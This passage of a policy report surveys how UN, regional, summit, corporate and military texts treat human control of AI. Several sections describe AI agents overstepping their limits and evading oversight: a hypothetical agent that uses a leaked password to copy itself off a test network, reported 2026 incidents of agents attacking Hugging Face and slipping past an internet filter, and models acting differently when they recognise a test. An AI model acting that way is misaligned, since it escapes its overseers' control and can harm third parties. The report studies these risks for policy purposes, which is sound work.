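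The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting must consult governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The April draft of the Compact had scheduled the first review two sessions earlier. At the review, governments could make human oversight more than a topic for discussion. They may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

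### Who wants the UN to govern AI

Under President Biden, the United States led the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which more than 120 other states backed (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). The text still protected each country's "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches". American officials have been much blunter under President Trump. On 24 September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's launch, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later, Aguirre reports, Trump told the Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common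 standards for testing models.

A government can hold the American view and still favour human oversight. It could, for example, require a stop button in AI systems at home while denying the UN any say in the matter. But many of the most capable systems come from American companies, so a UN rule that the United States ignored would not reach much of what it was meant to cover.

China and the Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, want more of the work to happen at the UN, where each of them has a seat. Most of them are outside the OECD and had no part in the Bletchley summit. More than 140 states co-sponsored China's resolution, according to China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). Fewer than 65 UN members are outside the G77, so most of the bloc must have co-sponsored it. In paragraph 12, the Assembly backs a "central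 and coordinating role" for the UN in "international development cooperation", which means aid and training, a narrower role than that of a regulator.

European governments have supported the new UN bodies while relying on their own binding rules. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on resolution 79/325, and *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the result as a milestone. On the day of the Panel's warning in September 2026, Finland and Norway led 22 countries in adopting a declaration that AI must stay under human control. This language is stronger than any in the Assembly's four texts, but the 22 countries didn't need agreement from the UN's other 171 members. The declaration is also not an EU position, since Norway is not in the EU.

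### What adoption without a vote shows

The Assembly adopted all three resolutions without a vote. In this procedure, its president asks whether there is any objection, and the text passes if no delegation requests a vote. A government may stay silent because it agrees, because it considers the text harmless, or because it doesn't want to be seen losing. The Chinese news agency Xinhua wrote, in a report carried by China Daily, that the Assembly had adopted China's resolution "unanimously", which wrongly suggests that all 193 members voted for it.

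Adoption without a vote can hide substantial disagreement, as it did with the Compact. The third revision went out under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline. More than ten states objected at this stage, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*. At the opening of the summit, Russia and several allies, including Belarus and North Korea, proposed an amendment to the Pact for the Future. The Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it, then adopted the Pact, with the Compact attached, without a vote.

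From the consensus on resolution 79/325, it is safer to infer only that no government disliked the text enough to demand a vote. Such consensus is easier to reach when a resolution treats human oversight only as a topic for discussion. Spain's foreign ministry sees the consensus as a sign of "broad support from the international community", but it is hard to count the United States as part of that support because its representative attacked global governance of AI less than a month later.

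Co-sponsorship is better evidence of support, because a government has to add its name. But China's text, which doesn't mention oversight, had more co-sponsors. The Assembly's members do vote on autonomous weapons, so anyone can look up which governments voted against.

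## Human control in ASEAN, African Union, Latin American and BRICS texts

ASEAN, Africa's human rights commission and China have all used the words "human control" in non-binding documents, but the General Assembly's texts on civil AI don't use them. Governments in these regions also care about another kind of control, which is whether their own country or a foreign company decides how the AI they depend on works.

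### How ASEAN matches human involvement to risk

ASEAN's *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024) calls for "human accountability and control" in the design, development and deployment of AI systems. The ten states that were then members developed it together, mainly for companies and agencies that build or use AI, and adoption is voluntary. Fong (2024) describes it as a practical guide for organisations rather than a policy playbook for governments, and lists its promotion of human involvement among its strengths.

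An organisation that follows the Guide rates the probability and severity of harm from each AI system. ASEAN leaves the definition of harm to each sector, but suggests considering people's livelihoods, their privacy and whether the harm can be undone. The ratings then help the organisation choose among three levels of human involvement.

| Category | What people do | ASEAN's example |
|---|---|---|
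| Human-in-the-loop | The system recommends and a person decides | A doctor makes the diagnosis after seeing the system's prediction |
| Human-over-the-loop | The system acts, and a person watches and can take over | A driver keeps her hands on the wheel of a self-driving car |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | The system acts "without the option of human override" | An online shop recommends products |

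The matrix and the three categories come from Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework* of 2020.

Suppose a rural lender in Indonesia uses an AI system to decide which rice farmers get loans for seed and fertiliser. A farmer who is wrongly refused may miss the planting season and lose months of income that a successful appeal after the season won't restore, so the severity is high. The lender tests the system on 10,000 old applications and finds that it would have wrongly refused 200 farmers, or 2%. ASEAN gives no threshold for probability, so the lender uses its own judgment and calls 2% low.

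The Guide gives conflicting advice on this combination of high severity and low probability. Its high-risk tier, where people should keep tight control, covers systems with "high severity of harm and/or high probability of harm". But it generally recommends a human in the loop for systems with high severity *and* high probability. The lender could therefore let the software refuse farmers on its own, with a supervisor watching a dashboard, and claim to be following the Guide.

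Only systems that score low on both scales count as minimal risk, so if the "and/or" makes every other combination high risk, the medium tier is empty. The drafters presumably meant at least one of the two mixed combinations to be medium.

The lender might also argue that human review is impractical, since ASEAN lets organisations consider whether it is "operationally feasible or meaningful" to involve a person. ASEAN gives high-speed financial trading as one example of where it isn't. The exception is realistic, but it doesn't depend on how dangerous a system is, and some systems are dangerous precisely because they act too fast for anyone to intervene. It wouldn't help the lender, because a loan decision can usually wait a day or two.

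It is probably best to let the software approve loans but have a loan officer decide every refusal. She would need to understand which factors led the system to recommend a refusal. ASEAN warns of a "rubber stamping risk", in which a reviewer gets so used to a system being right that she approves its occasional mistake out of "muscle memory". ASEAN also recommends considering whether the system's output is the reviewer's only evidence or one of a dozen inputs.

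Unlike UNESCO's paragraphs on human determination and the Council of Europe's commentary, the Guide mentions time, advising that the reviewer "should take the time and effort" to assess each recommendation. This advice is for the reviewer, not the manager who sets her workload, but a separate checklist for organisations covers whether staff have the training and resources they need.

ASEAN's examples show how loosely organisations can interpret human involvement. Singapore's government has a central group approve its AI language products before outsiders test them and again before release, which gives people control over the launch. For public-facing products, the Guide describes robustness tests, simulated attacks and limits on the number of queries, none of which puts a person in charge of an individual answer. The Singapore education ministry's adaptive learning system is a better example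 of human control. Teachers can add their own recommendations to the software's, and after they asked for more control, the ministry planned to let them add their own teaching materials too.

### Shutdown and loss of control in the ASEAN texts

Under the Guide's safety principle, people should be able to intervene when an AI system makes unsafe decisions, or the system should be able to "safely disengage itself" without human involvement. An annexed questionnaire covers how staff would take control of safety-critical systems, and suggests considering whether controls for a "graceful shutdown" are "necessary and feasible". ASEAN adapted the questionnaire from a Singaporean one of January 2020. ASEAN's question about shutdown came three months before the OECD adopted its override clause. The question is more practical than the clause because someone has to write an answer, though the clause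 has no exception for feasibility.

ASEAN published a supplement on generative AI at a meeting of its digital ministers in January 2025. Juwita (2025) reported in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* that member states can decide whether to adopt the supplement's recommendations. In the supplement, ASEAN (2025) repeats the call for human accountability and control but adds that control "may also shift between deployers, developers and users".

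ASEAN proposes shared responsibility, an idea from cloud computing, where the provider and the customer agree in advance on who is responsible for what. This would help with the OECD clause, which does not name anyone responsible for an override. But so far ASEAN has only suggested forums that might produce a voluntary framework.

The supplement also covers loss of control, among risks "for future consideration". ASEAN says experts disagree over whether AI could become "fully autonomous and independent of human constraint", but broadly agree that existing technology couldn't. It wrote this eighteen months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The supplement also describes self-improving systems that might pursue goals harmful to people without human oversight. On safety research, it mainly recommends that members share their findings and that any national AI safety institutes talk to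 each other.

In a later roadmap for 2025 to 2030, which builds on the Guide, ASEAN (2025) aims to promote responsible AI in a way that fits each country's "specific needs, priorities, and capabilities". This flexibility is realistic for a region that includes both Singapore and Laos, but neighbouring countries could then require very different levels of human review for the same loan software.

### The African call for a human rights principle

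The strongest African statement on human control is Resolution 473 of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the continent's main human rights treaty. The Commission adopted the resolution in February 2021, nine months before UNESCO adopted its Recommendation. According to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the Commission called on states to maintain human control over AI and wanted this requirement codified as a human rights principle.

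Codifying human control as a human rights principle would matter because people could then bring claims under it. A farmer could argue that a state-owned lender had violated her rights by leaving a loan decision to software, whereas under ASEAN's Guide she could only complain that the lender had not followed the Guide's advice. But the resolution does not bind states. The Commission committed to a study that would develop standards, which a court would need to judge whether a loan officer who approves everything on her screen is in control.

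The African Union's foreign ministers and other government representatives adopted the Continental Strategy in Accra in July 2024. It is a development plan with fifteen areas of action, including farming, health, skills and computing power. It also calls for ethical principles and technical safety standards. According to the OECD's policy database, the strategy is to be implemented in phases from 2025 to 2030, with a midterm review in 2027. The African Union could use the review to check whether governments have acted on Resolution 473.

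UNESCO gave technical support for the Strategy, and members of its staff are among the contributors, but the African Union summarises UNESCO's ten principles inaccurately. Its list includes "human autonomy" but omits "human oversight and determination", the principle about who decides. "Human autonomy" and "prevention of harm", which is also on the list, both appear in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, so the drafters may have mixed up the two sources.

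The Strategy's definition of AI also resembles older OECD language. It covers systems that pursue "a set of objectives identified by humans", much like the "human-defined objectives" that the OECD dropped from its definition in November 2023. ASEAN's definition closely follows the OECD's 2019 wording but omits "human-defined". The difference could matter if humans lost control of a system. If the system pursued a goal that nobody had given it, its developer could argue that the African definition did not cover it, though a sensible regulator would reject the argument.

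The clearest regional contribution is Ubuntu, an African philosophy which, in the words of the African Union's Strategy, "respects collective community over individuality". In most international texts, oversight means one official checking one decision. Under an approach based on Ubuntu, six villages that share irrigation water might instead decide together whether to use an AI system to divide it, and when to stop. The African Union doesn't draw this conclusion itself, and includes Ubuntu under diversity and culture, not control.

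### Latin America builds on UNESCO

According to the African Union, the Santiago Declaration of October 2023 represented twenty Latin American and Caribbean countries and drew on UNESCO's Recommendation. Its aims include regional cooperation on AI regulation and better regional capacity.

The Spanish version of UNESCO's principle of human oversight and determination is *supervisión y decisión humanas*, or "human oversight and decision". The Spanish is plainer because it is harder to claim a human *decisión* when no person chose anything. In English, an office could argue that it had "determined" a case by accepting responsibility for the software's result. The two versions are meant to have the same meaning, so the Spanish wording is a reason to read the English strictly, not evidence of a separate Latin American standard.

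The South American trade bloc MERCOSUR followed in November 2023 with a declaration on human rights principles for AI, which the ITU lists among multilateral initiatives. In October 2024, governments met again in Montevideo and adopted another declaration with a regional roadmap. Both declarations are political documents, like the Santiago text.

### Does China say that AI must always remain under human control?

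The Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, states that research and development entities should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", in the official English version. This is an accurate translation of the Chinese phrase 始终处于人类控制之下, including the word "always", since *shizhong* (始终) means "from beginning to end".

The Chinese sentence differs from the English in two small ways. First, it has no word for "should" and describes what developers do, which is common in Chinese policy documents. This makes it sound firmer, but the Initiative isn't binding in either language. Second, *renlei* (人类) means humankind, while the English "human" could refer to one person or to people in general. If the Indonesian lender could not stop its software but the developer's engineers could, the software would arguably still be under humankind's control.

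The sentence has no qualifier such as "as appropriate", so it is more absolute than anything in the OECD or UNESCO texts. But it is addressed to developers and does not commit governments to checking their work. It also gives no method of control, such as a stop button or human approval of important decisions.

In September 2021, a committee of experts advising the Chinese government published more specific ethical norms for AI, which contain the same phrase. There it follows the rights to refuse an AI service and, at any time, to leave an interaction with AI or suspend an AI system's operation. The international version keeps the general phrase but omits the right to stop a system, which would have been the most useful part for a farmer or a loan officer.

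China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 includes *anquan kekong* (安全可控), "safe and controllable", among its principles. The phrase doesn't identify who does the controlling. Chinese regulators had used it about a decade earlier, when they wanted banks to buy "secure and controllable" equipment, and foreign suppliers complained that this meant Chinese equipment. In the Action Plan, the principle appears next to respect for sovereignty, so it could cover a state's control over its technology as well as an operator's control over a machine.

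### Control as national sovereignty

In July 2025, the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies including Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro. The group had agreed to set up an AI study group two years earlier, according to the ITU. The leaders put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and also stressed national sovereignty and the right to development. Under China's 2023 Initiative, companies that supply AI abroad should similarly respect the customer country's sovereignty and obey its laws.

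These concerns reflect Africa's dependence on AI developed elsewhere. The African Union notes that training data usually come from developed countries, and that the United States, China, the EU, the United Kingdom and India dominate AI development. It describes an AI research centre in the Republic of Congo whose aims include "Africa's sovereignty over modern digital tools". In April 2025, a summit in Kigali produced an Africa Declaration on AI that proposed a $60 billion fund, partly to pay for computing power on the continent.

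In Southeast Asia, the usual approach is to build language models locally. ASEAN describes ThaiLLM, a public project to train an open-source model on Thai text, as a way of "reducing reliance on foreign AI solutions". Vietnam has PhoGPT and Singapore has SEA-LION, which supports eleven languages. These projects also aim to improve quality, since Western models perform less well in Thai or Vietnamese. They provide only partial independence, because Singapore has built some versions of SEA-LION on models released by Google and Meta.

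National control can make human control easier. Unlike the welfare ministry that rented foreign software, an Indonesian lender with a local model could have it corrected at home, and no foreign supplier could withdraw it during the planting season. But the farmer would be no better off if the lender still let the model refuse her a loan without review. She would be better protected by a foreign model if a loan officer carefully checked its refusals.

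The two kinds of control can also conflict. A government that runs its own model on its own servers can change or stop it at any time, but it can also hide the model's mistakes and reject outside inspection as interference in its internal affairs. People affected by the system may have less protection than if their government had rented the model from a company that foreign regulators could inspect.

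## Loss of control in the AI summit declarations and company commitments

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. A loan program that wrongly refuses a farmer is still under its operators' control, and a loan officer can correct the decision. Since 2023, diplomats have also written about systems that might escape such correction.

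Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, on repairing software inside a closed network. The agent finds a password that someone left in a file, copies itself to a rented server outside the network, and is still working there an hour after the engineers planned to end the test. A right to human review would not help, because the agent hasn't made a decision about a person. The engineers need to find the copy and have a way to stop it.

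### Control at Bletchley and self-replication in the G7 code

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments mentioned human oversight in connection with everyday uses of AI, such as in housing and employment. In a separate paragraph on "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day, they warned of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (UK government copy).

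"Misuse" covers a criminal who tells a model to break into a hospital's computers. If a model breaks in although nobody wanted it to, like the agent in the example, that falls under "issues of control", a phrase vague enough to include a model that misunderstands an instruction. The governments attributed both kinds of risk partly to capabilities that "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict", and accepted that the harm could be catastrophic.

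The Bletchley Declaration's description of the risks was a lot for 28 countries, including China and the United States, to agree on. Their plans were more modest: to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop national policies, including tools for safety testing. The governments said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but didn't describe any test result that should make a developer stop.

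The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, had published a voluntary code for developers that same week, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It lists seven kinds of risk that companies should pay attention to, "as appropriate", when they test their models. One is the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models".

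The G7 code's wording on models that copy themselves or train other models is easier to act on than Bletchley's phrase, because an engineer can test whether a model is able to copy itself. The G7 recommended testing in secure environments and at several points in a system's life, above all before release. But the wording applies whether or not anyone gave permission, so read literally it covers a developer who deliberately uses a large model to train a smaller one, which is routine engineering. The code also contains nothing on human oversight or shutdown. It does tell organisations not to develop or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it doesn't define "substantial".

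### Evading oversight in the Seoul Ministerial Statement

Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative were much more specific the following May, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". A model might do this by getting round safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or by replicating and adapting "without explicit human approval or permission". The last condition fixes the problem with the G7's wording, because the Seoul text covers the agent on the rented server but not an engineer's backup copy.

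Capability and propensity require different tests. A tester can check whether a model is able to copy itself by telling it to do so and giving it the tools. Testing whether it tends to copy itself involves giving it an ordinary task and watching what it does. The propensity result is harder to trust, since a model may behave well because it has recognised the test. A developer who finds that a model lacks the capability has less need to worry about its propensity, at least until the next model.

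The ministers acknowledged "the necessity of preventing" misalignment and gave "the capacity for meaningful human oversight" as an example of a safeguard. This is a little circular, because the risk is that a system evades oversight. The safeguard works only if the overseers keep a control the system can't bypass, such as a physical switch on the servers.

The statement's next steps are tentative. Ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers to identify thresholds of severe risk, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared thresholds, which makes a plan to prepare proposals sound firmer than it was. China, Brazil and Ireland had been at Bletchley but did not sign this statement.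 Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

### What Paris and New Delhi left out

The Paris statement of February 2025, on *Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, contained no shared thresholds and didn't mention loss of control. The signatories praised the two earlier summits for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. Their own promises on risk were about information integrity and AI transparency.

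Fifty-eight countries signed, together with the EU and the African Union (Business Standard, 2025). China was among the signatories, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The American government warned that regulation could slow innovation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough to address national security. "National security" usually means hostile states and terrorists, which belong to the misuse half of Bletchley's sentence, so the British refusal may not have been a defence of the Bletchley agenda.

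The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was about sharing the benefits of AI. Its motto was a Sanskrit phrase translated as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" (AI Impact Summit, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists secure and trusted AI as one of the declaration's seven themes, alongside economic growth, science and skills.

One sentence on risk in the 2026 declaration closely resembles one from Bletchley, but its wording is weaker. In 2023, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of ways to address them, was "especially urgent". In 2026, they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and the sentence no longer mentioned ways to address them. None of the passages on risk that Free Malaysia Today quotes concerns systems that evade oversight. Governments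 instead recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. They also proposed a Trusted AI Commons, which Financial Express' *AI summit ends with vision for collaborative AI* describes as a shared repository of tools, benchmarks and best practices. The repository could include tests for self-replication if someone contributed them.

The reported number of signatories varies by date and source. Free Malaysia Today gives 86 countries, while Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88 countries and international organisations. The total later reached 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. India had delayed the text by a day to collect more signatories.

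The United States, the United Kingdom and China all signed. The American position does not seem to have changed since Paris, because the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took American support as a sign that AI companies approved of the agenda. That may be unfair to some of the other signatories, who came for access to computing power and training. But the text probably requires little of its signatories, since the United States could sign it the day after rejecting global governance.

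### How the companies' pledge works

The most detailed promise to come out of the summits belongs to companies. Sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. The leaders' declaration from the same summit, as published by the UK government, only "notes" them, so no government undertook to enforce them. The text is available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. It sets out a procedure:

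1. The company assesses a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explains how it chose them.
3. It checks whether the model has crossed a threshold, or how close it is.
4. It applies mitigations, such as changing the model's behaviour or guarding its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.
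5. It goes on developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. "In the extreme", it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose the company with the runaway agent decides not to tolerate a model that copies itself to an outside server in more than one test run in a hundred. Its new model does so in eight runs in a hundred. The engineers remove stored passwords, block outgoing connections and run the tests again. They may continue if the model now fails every time, but they have to stop if it still succeeds in eight runs in a hundred, even if it is half trained and has cost a lot of money.

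The weakness is that the company makes nearly every judgement. It writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the mitigations are good enough. It could have set the threshold at ten runs in a hundred and carried on without changing anything. Companies should define thresholds that can be assessed, with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in checking their compliance.

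The pledge also doesn't list the risks that need a threshold, and it doesn't mention loss of control. The ministers who met in Seoul described in some detail how systems might evade oversight, but a company could meet the wording of the Commitments by publishing a framework that covers only biological weapons and cyberattacks.

### Who published a framework, and what the frameworks cover

Each company was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Four more companies (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI) joined days before the summit, MLex (2025) reported, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and originally proposed this kind of framework.

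METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The six include all three Chinese signatories. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, which METR didn't count as a framework.

How many of the twelve cover loss of control depends on what counts as covering it. The table sorts them by the threats METR found in each and shows whether the company set a condition for halting development.

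| What the framework covers | Companies | Condition for halting development |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, by name | Naver, xAI | Neither |
| Misalignment or autonomous replication | Google DeepMind, Magic | Both |
| Automated AI research, self-improvement or advanced autonomy | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | All except Amazon |
| Autonomy only as a factor in other risks | Nvidia | Yes |
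| None of these | Cohere, G42, Meta | G42 and Meta |

By a strict count the number is therefore two, and a fair count is probably four. Google DeepMind's "misalignment" and Magic's "autonomous replication and adaptation" are close to what the Seoul ministers described. Automated research is less close, because a model that can do the work of AI researchers might help to produce systems that nobody controls, but it might also follow its instructions exactly.

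Naver and xAI name loss of control in their frameworks, but METR found that both set conditions only for halting deployment, not development. This leaves a gap because a system can escape before its release, as the agent in the example did during a test. Of the twelve companies, METR found that nine had a condition for halting deployment and eight had one for halting development. Only six had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Seoul pledge includes both, so fewer than a third of its signatories had put its last step fully into a published framework.

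Part of the procedure has since become law in California. Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, so these companies must now address loss of control in their frameworks, though they still choose their own thresholds.

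### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

METR's count predates a change at Anthropic, which in 2023 became the first company to adopt such a framework. Anthropic's rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026, three days after the New Delhi declaration came out. The old version committed the company to pausing development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new one, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

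The case for this condition is that a pause by one company may not make anyone safer. If Anthropic stopped for six months while a less careful rival went on, the rival would have the most advanced model. The Seoul pledge was partly meant to address that worry, because the leading companies all made the same promise. But the pledge has no enforcement mechanism, so each company still has to guess what the others will do.

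Whether Anthropic broke the pledge depends on how the text is read. The sentence on not developing or deploying a model "at all" has no exception for companies that are behind in a race. But the signatories reserved the right to change their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" as the science evolves, provided that they explain the change in public, and the promise to halt is in paragraph IV. Anthropic could therefore argue that the text allowed the change. That reading is reasonable, but it means any signatory can rewrite the pledge when keeping it becomes difficult.

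### OpenAI's pauses and shelved release

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused work voluntarily within six months after Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported news about Anthropic under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber capability in the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and it stopped those parts of its internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it later explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it classed Astra's cyber capability as critical. Two days later it began releasing the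 model to selected customers, with the public version set to refuse advanced cyber requests.

This more or less follows the Seoul procedure. OpenAI had published a threshold and concluded that Astra crossed it. Its framework, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards for a critical model even during development. The company added safeguards and went ahead after judging them sufficient, a judgment on which it had the final say.

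But the pauses also followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. The framework that METR reviewed tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and self-improvement, but had no category for agents that act outside their instructions. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. So the company seems to have reacted to what its systems had done, and it had not yet written a threshold for that behaviour.

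On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses in which they could operate tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident of its additional safeguards, and only OpenAI can declare that this condition has been met.

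It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Of the events of 2026, this comes closest to a company refusing to deploy a model because of a control problem. The case was easy in one respect, because business customers don't want an agent that enters systems without permission, so caution also made commercial sense. A harder test would be a model that customers love and whose only failure is in a laboratory test for self-replication.

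### The dialogue between the United States and China

None of the summit texts gives governments a way to warn each other that an AI system has escaped human control. The United States announced such an arrangement with China on 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. It consists of a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

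The United States and China had little shared text to build on. The United States did not endorse the Paris statement, and China did not endorse the Seoul ministers' statement, which contains the description of evasion. Both accepted the phrase "issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration.

The United States and China already differ over what to call their AI talks. In the American account, both sides agreed to the term "super intelligence". China said it valued the US use of the term, but its own statement a day later used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The American name suggests talks about systems far more capable than people, where loss of control would be an obvious subject, while the Chinese name could cover almost anything, including chips and trade.

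The channel may be more useful than the dialogue because it needs less agreement. If the escaped agent were running on a rented server in Shanghai and began breaking into Chinese companies from there, officials in Beijing might well mistake this for an American attack. American officials could call to tell them that no one had ordered it and which machine to unplug. This would work only if the Chinese officials believed the caller and the American government knew about the escape. In July, OpenAI took about a week from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

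## Meaningful human control and appropriate human judgement in military declarations

Developers want to regain control of an AI agent that escapes from a test, but an army that launches an autonomous weapon intends it to act without further orders. Governments therefore argue about how much a person must decide before the launch, and whether anyone must still be able to intervene afterwards.

The phrase "meaningful human control" sets a minimum level of human control for every use of force. The rival American phrase, "appropriate human judgement", allows a military to conclude that one human decision at launch is enough.

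### How Article 36 came to ask for meaningful human control

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". His ministry's doctrine was less clear. It had said in 2011 that going from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". The ministry thought such firing would be legal if the system properly assessed the rules that protect civilians.

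Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with a treaty provision on the legal review of new weapons, responded that April. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and gave three requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and planners know the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's likely effects and why the system has suggested a particular object as a target.
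- **Action.** A person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

Article 36 added that setting a weapon's parameters in advance was "clearly not sufficient", because someone would set them even for a fully autonomous weapon. Article 36 (2016) put more weight on technology and timing, asking for predictable, reliable and transparent technology and for "timely human judgement and action" with a chance to intervene. Most later versions of meaningful human control combine an operator who understands the system with limits on target, time and place, and some ability to intervene.

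*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) explains why the word "meaningful" matters. A person who presses "fire" because a computer tells her to, without understanding the situation, isn't in control in any substantive sense. The same is true of a caseworker who approves three hundred refusals on her screen without understanding the cases.

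In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a more abstract account, which linked control to moral responsibility. As Liu and Xu (2025) describe it in *Human-controllable AI*, whatever produces an action must respond to reasons for and against it, and the person responsible must own that process. Liu and Xu credit the two philosophers with the concept in one passage and the campaign group Article 36 with the term in another, but Article 36's paper is five years older.

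The phrase spread quickly among diplomats, partly because it was vague. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit its "constructive ambiguity", which let governments talk without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins. In a later paper, Article 36 itself called the term a placeholder. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, control over a weapon system could mean that engineers tested it and a general approved it, even if nobody knew about a given strike.

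### Appropriate judgement in Directive 3000.09

The American formula, a few months older, comes from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012. The directive is an internal policy, not an international commitment or a statute. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

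The department reissued it in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, described the new version as the first major update. Garamone (2023) said in the Pentagon article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the core was unchanged, but the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) altered several details.

| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
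|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | "Appropriate levels" | The same |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | May select any targets except people | May select only equipment, but may also defend uncrewed vehicles |
| Armed drones that lose communications | Semi-autonomous systems must not select new targets | No separate rule |
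| Waiver of senior review in urgent cases | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception, though another paragraph requires legal reviews |

Adding geographic limits brought the directive closer to what campaigners want. The lack of a rule on lost communications probably matters less than it seems, because the directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. A weapon that chose new targets after losing contact would no longer fit that definition.

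Neither version of the directive defines "appropriate" or prohibits autonomous weapons as a class. Three senior officials must approve autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories before formal development, and again before fielding. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) emphasised that the longer text still did not forbid developing or deploying such weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) saw the directive as a sign that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called it an inadequate response to the dangers.

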